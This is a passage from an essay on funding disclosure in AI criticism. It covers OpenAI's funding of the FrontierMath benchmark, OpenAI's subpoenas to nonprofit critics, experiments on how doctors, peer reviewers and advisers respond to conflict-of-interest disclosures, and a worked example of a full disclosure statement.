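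The following month, one of Epoch AI's contractors drew attention to this in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor wrote that Epoch AI had not actively told the mathematicians who was paying, and believed even some of the paper's authors had not known. The contractor had also heard that OpenAI could see the problems and answers.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, confirmed most of this in the comments and apologised. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing the funder, or the funder's access to the data, until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one.

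Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions to all but 50, a "holdout" set that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. That restriction explains why the public did not know about OpenAI. The contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, so it does not explain why many of the mathematicians did not know that one was involved.

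There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Besiroglu said the company had promised verbally not to. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate but would not vouch for it before an independent test. The AI critic Gary Marcus was harsher, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's public presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific perspective.

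Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a company can benefit from a private test without training on it, by running the test on many small experimental models and keeping whichever changes raise the score. Some thought contributors had meant to help warn of dangerous abilities but had instead given a developer a target to aim for. Disclosing a sponsor late still lets readers discount the result, but it doesn't let a mathematician who would have refused the job withdraw the problem.

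The holdout set was a useful but weak safeguard, because it could reveal only a large unfair advantage. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI had, its score on the 50 holdout problems could differ by up to about 13 percentage points through chance alone (at the 95% level).

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that the organization had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. He promised that for future benchmarks it would keep ownership, offer AI companies equal access, tell all contributors who was paying, and release nothing without naming the funders. According to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, Epoch AI held out 20 of the 50 problems (40%, up from a sixth) in a harder FrontierMath set that OpenAI had also commissioned.

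Epoch AI discloses the amounts of most donations on its funding page but not what companies pay it for work, so readers know that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath but not how much. A LessWrong commenter used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Later in 2025, OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Elon Musk was suing to stop it from becoming a for-profit company, and several non-profits also opposed the change. OpenAI's lawyers sent some of these non-profits subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. By 20 October, at least seven groups had reported receiving one (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

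One was The Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. OpenAI asked for every donor's name, with dates and amounts, and for all documents about OpenAI's governance and restructuring. Johnston told Field that he did not mind a question about Musk, but that his group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. OpenAI could have learned how small the group was from its tax return, but not who its donors were.

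OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three employees and had worked on SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. *OpenAI #15*, a post by thezvi that is openly hostile to OpenAI, reproduced the nine requests. Most concerned Musk or Meta, but one covered all of Encode's funders and another covered all its documents and communications about SB 53. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics.

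Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine part of a lawsuit and said lawyers normally start with broad requests and then negotiate. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, though Calvin said the company had used a letter to the governor to try to gut the bill.

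Kwon also suggested that The Midas Project had suddenly appeared around the time of Musk's lawsuit. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston replied that the project was 19 months old and had once described Musk's AI company as so badly run that it made OpenAI look saintly.

Kwon's basic question was fair, because a group that takes one side in a lawsuit between rivals ought to say whether a rival pays it. The suspicion had some basis for one recipient, the Future of Life Institute. Musk had given it $10 million in 2015, although that gift was public and ten years old. But OpenAI did not need Encode's messages about a state law, or the names of donors unconnected to Musk, to find out whether he was funding these groups. In August, a judge who had allowed part of this investigation said the court was reconsidering after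 seeing how much OpenAI was asking for.

The demands were costly even for groups that handed over little. Free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, at least one because of the dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that the tactics risked making the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

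American courts have long recognised that forced disclosure can frighten people away from a cause. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had faced violence and lost jobs. AI campaigners face much smaller dangers, but a donor who works in the industry might still worry that their employer would find out.

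OpenAI could have learned what it needed less intrusively if each group had stated under oath whether it had received money from Musk, Meta or anyone acting for them, and a neutral lawyer had checked the answer against the donor list. By Kwon's account, most of OpenAI's questions were unanswered when the time for gathering evidence ended. OpenAI still won the case against Musk, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports.

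### What readers do with a disclosure

People who argue over disclosure rules assume that readers will use the information. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested this on 269 internal medicine specialists. Each read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied whether a trial was well designed and whether its summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody as the funder.

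The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a strong trial as after a middling one. Naming a company as the funder multiplied those odds by 0.68 compared with naming no funder, and by 0.52 compared with naming the NIH. On a logarithmic scale, naming a company instead of no funder offset about a third of the benefit of a strong trial.

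The doctors discounted company-funded trials about as much when the design was strong as when it was weak. This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder. The published record gives doctors some reason to be suspicious, but a large trial that a company registered in advance deserves less suspicion than a small one made public only after it succeeded.

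The experiment may also have exaggerated the effect. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions that the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, which may have prompted them to appear skeptical. Later experiments found less of an effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of an invented drug as no less credible when they learned that a company had paid for it, but they were more critical when its result was positive. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence.

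Reviewers who read entire papers may ignore disclosures altogether. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that ran for more than three years and involved 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, saw the authors' full conflict-of-interest forms.

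Reviewers who saw the disclosure forms rated manuscripts 2.74 out of 5 for overall quality on average, and those who did not rated them 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the form and 2.85 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were in the opposite direction from what supporters of disclosure would expect. The reviewers had said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked what score they would have given in the other group, they gave almost the same scores as before.

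UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that reviewers did not know what to do with the forms because nobody had given them clear guidance. Or they may have needed the forms less than the doctors in Kesselheim's study, who had only a summary and had to take much of it on trust. A reviewer with the full manuscript can look for faults directly. The result also doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, since some authors with conflicts write good papers.

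Gekker and colleagues wrote in RAND's statement that research shows reviewers examine a paper more sharply when they know about the authors' conflicts of interest. John and colleagues found no sign of this, which casts doubt on the claim. RAND's procedure might still work, because RAND gave its reviewers two specific questions that the journal's reviewers did not have.

### What disclosing does to the adviser

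Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in several jars after seeing them only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jars closely. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their guesser was accurate, while others earned more when the guess was high.

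| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, and the guesser did not know | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, and the guesser knew | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers exaggerated by $4 more when the guesser knew about their incentive. Guessers became more suspicious, but not enough to offset this, and their guesses rose by $1.33. Disclosure reduced guessers' earnings and increased advisers' earnings. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have expected guessers to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate, or may have felt it was acceptable to mislead a guesser who had been warned.

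Judging a jar of coins is very different from forecasting AI. The advisers also gave advice to strangers and had no reputation to lose, whereas a critic who exaggerates in public may face criticism for it for years. Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure reduced bias when people who received bad advice could have the adviser punished. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and found that those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it.

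This suggests disclosing the terms of paid criticism before the work starts, while the critic can still refuse or renegotiate them. A critic who knows that readers will see a clause giving the sponsor a veto has a reason to ask for its removal. A disclosure that appears only at the end of a finished report comes too late to change the terms, and it may leave the critic feeling free to exaggerate.

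### A disclosure written out

Suppose a data-centre company pays a consultant to criticise a forecast that AI will soon automate AI research. The company, the forecast and the sums are invented. The consultant could tell readers:

> Halden Compute, which builds data centres, paid me $18,000 for this critique of the Meridian forecast. Supporters of a bill that would limit new data centres cite the forecast, so Halden would gain if people stopped believing it. The fee covered 90 hours at $200 an hour and did not depend on my conclusions. Halden has not promised me more work, but I would like some. My contract let me publish whatever I found. Halden read a draft and asked for four changes. I made two, both corrections of fact, and the appendix lists all four. Halden tells me it also hired two other critics, under contracts that let it decide whether to publish. Neither critique has appeared.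 In the past three years I have received $40,000 from Halden for a report on electricity demand and a $65,000 grant from the Larch Foundation, which also funds the Meridian forecasters. I own no shares in AI, chip or data-centre companies. In 2024, before Halden approached me, I wrote that I did not expect AI to automate research before 2040.

The opening explains how the sponsor would profit, as RAND's statement did. The consultant also admits to hoping for more work, which no contract would show. The date of the earlier opinion suggests that Halden chose a consultant who already agreed with it, rather than changing the consultant's mind.

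The two missing critiques matter more than the fee. Suppose a competent critic has an 80% chance of reporting a serious fault if the forecast is badly flawed, and a 30% chance if it is sound. One critical report then favours "flawed" by 2.7 to 1. Suppose also that the critics worked independently and that Halden withheld the other two reports because they found no serious fault. The probability of one critical report and two favourable ones, in that order, is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%, if the forecast is flawed, and 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 14.7%, if it is sound. The evidence now favours the forecast by 4.6 to 1, so disclosing unpublished work can reverse what a reader should conclude from a published critique. The calculation is no reason to dismiss a specific error that readers can check for themselves.

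A group campaigning for a pause in AI development should disclose the same facts to readers if it hires someone to criticize a forecast that AI will improve slowly, even though the group has no product to sell.

Smaller payments need shorter disclosures. The winner of an AI 2027 bounty could write, "The forecasters paid me $500 after publication for pointing out mistakes they acknowledged." A video creator could say at the start, "Halden Compute, which builds data centres, paid me $5,000 to make this and approved the script."

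The consultant knows about the other two critics only because Halden mentioned them. Halden should therefore publish its own list of the critiques it commissions, with the date and terms of each, before any critic starts work.
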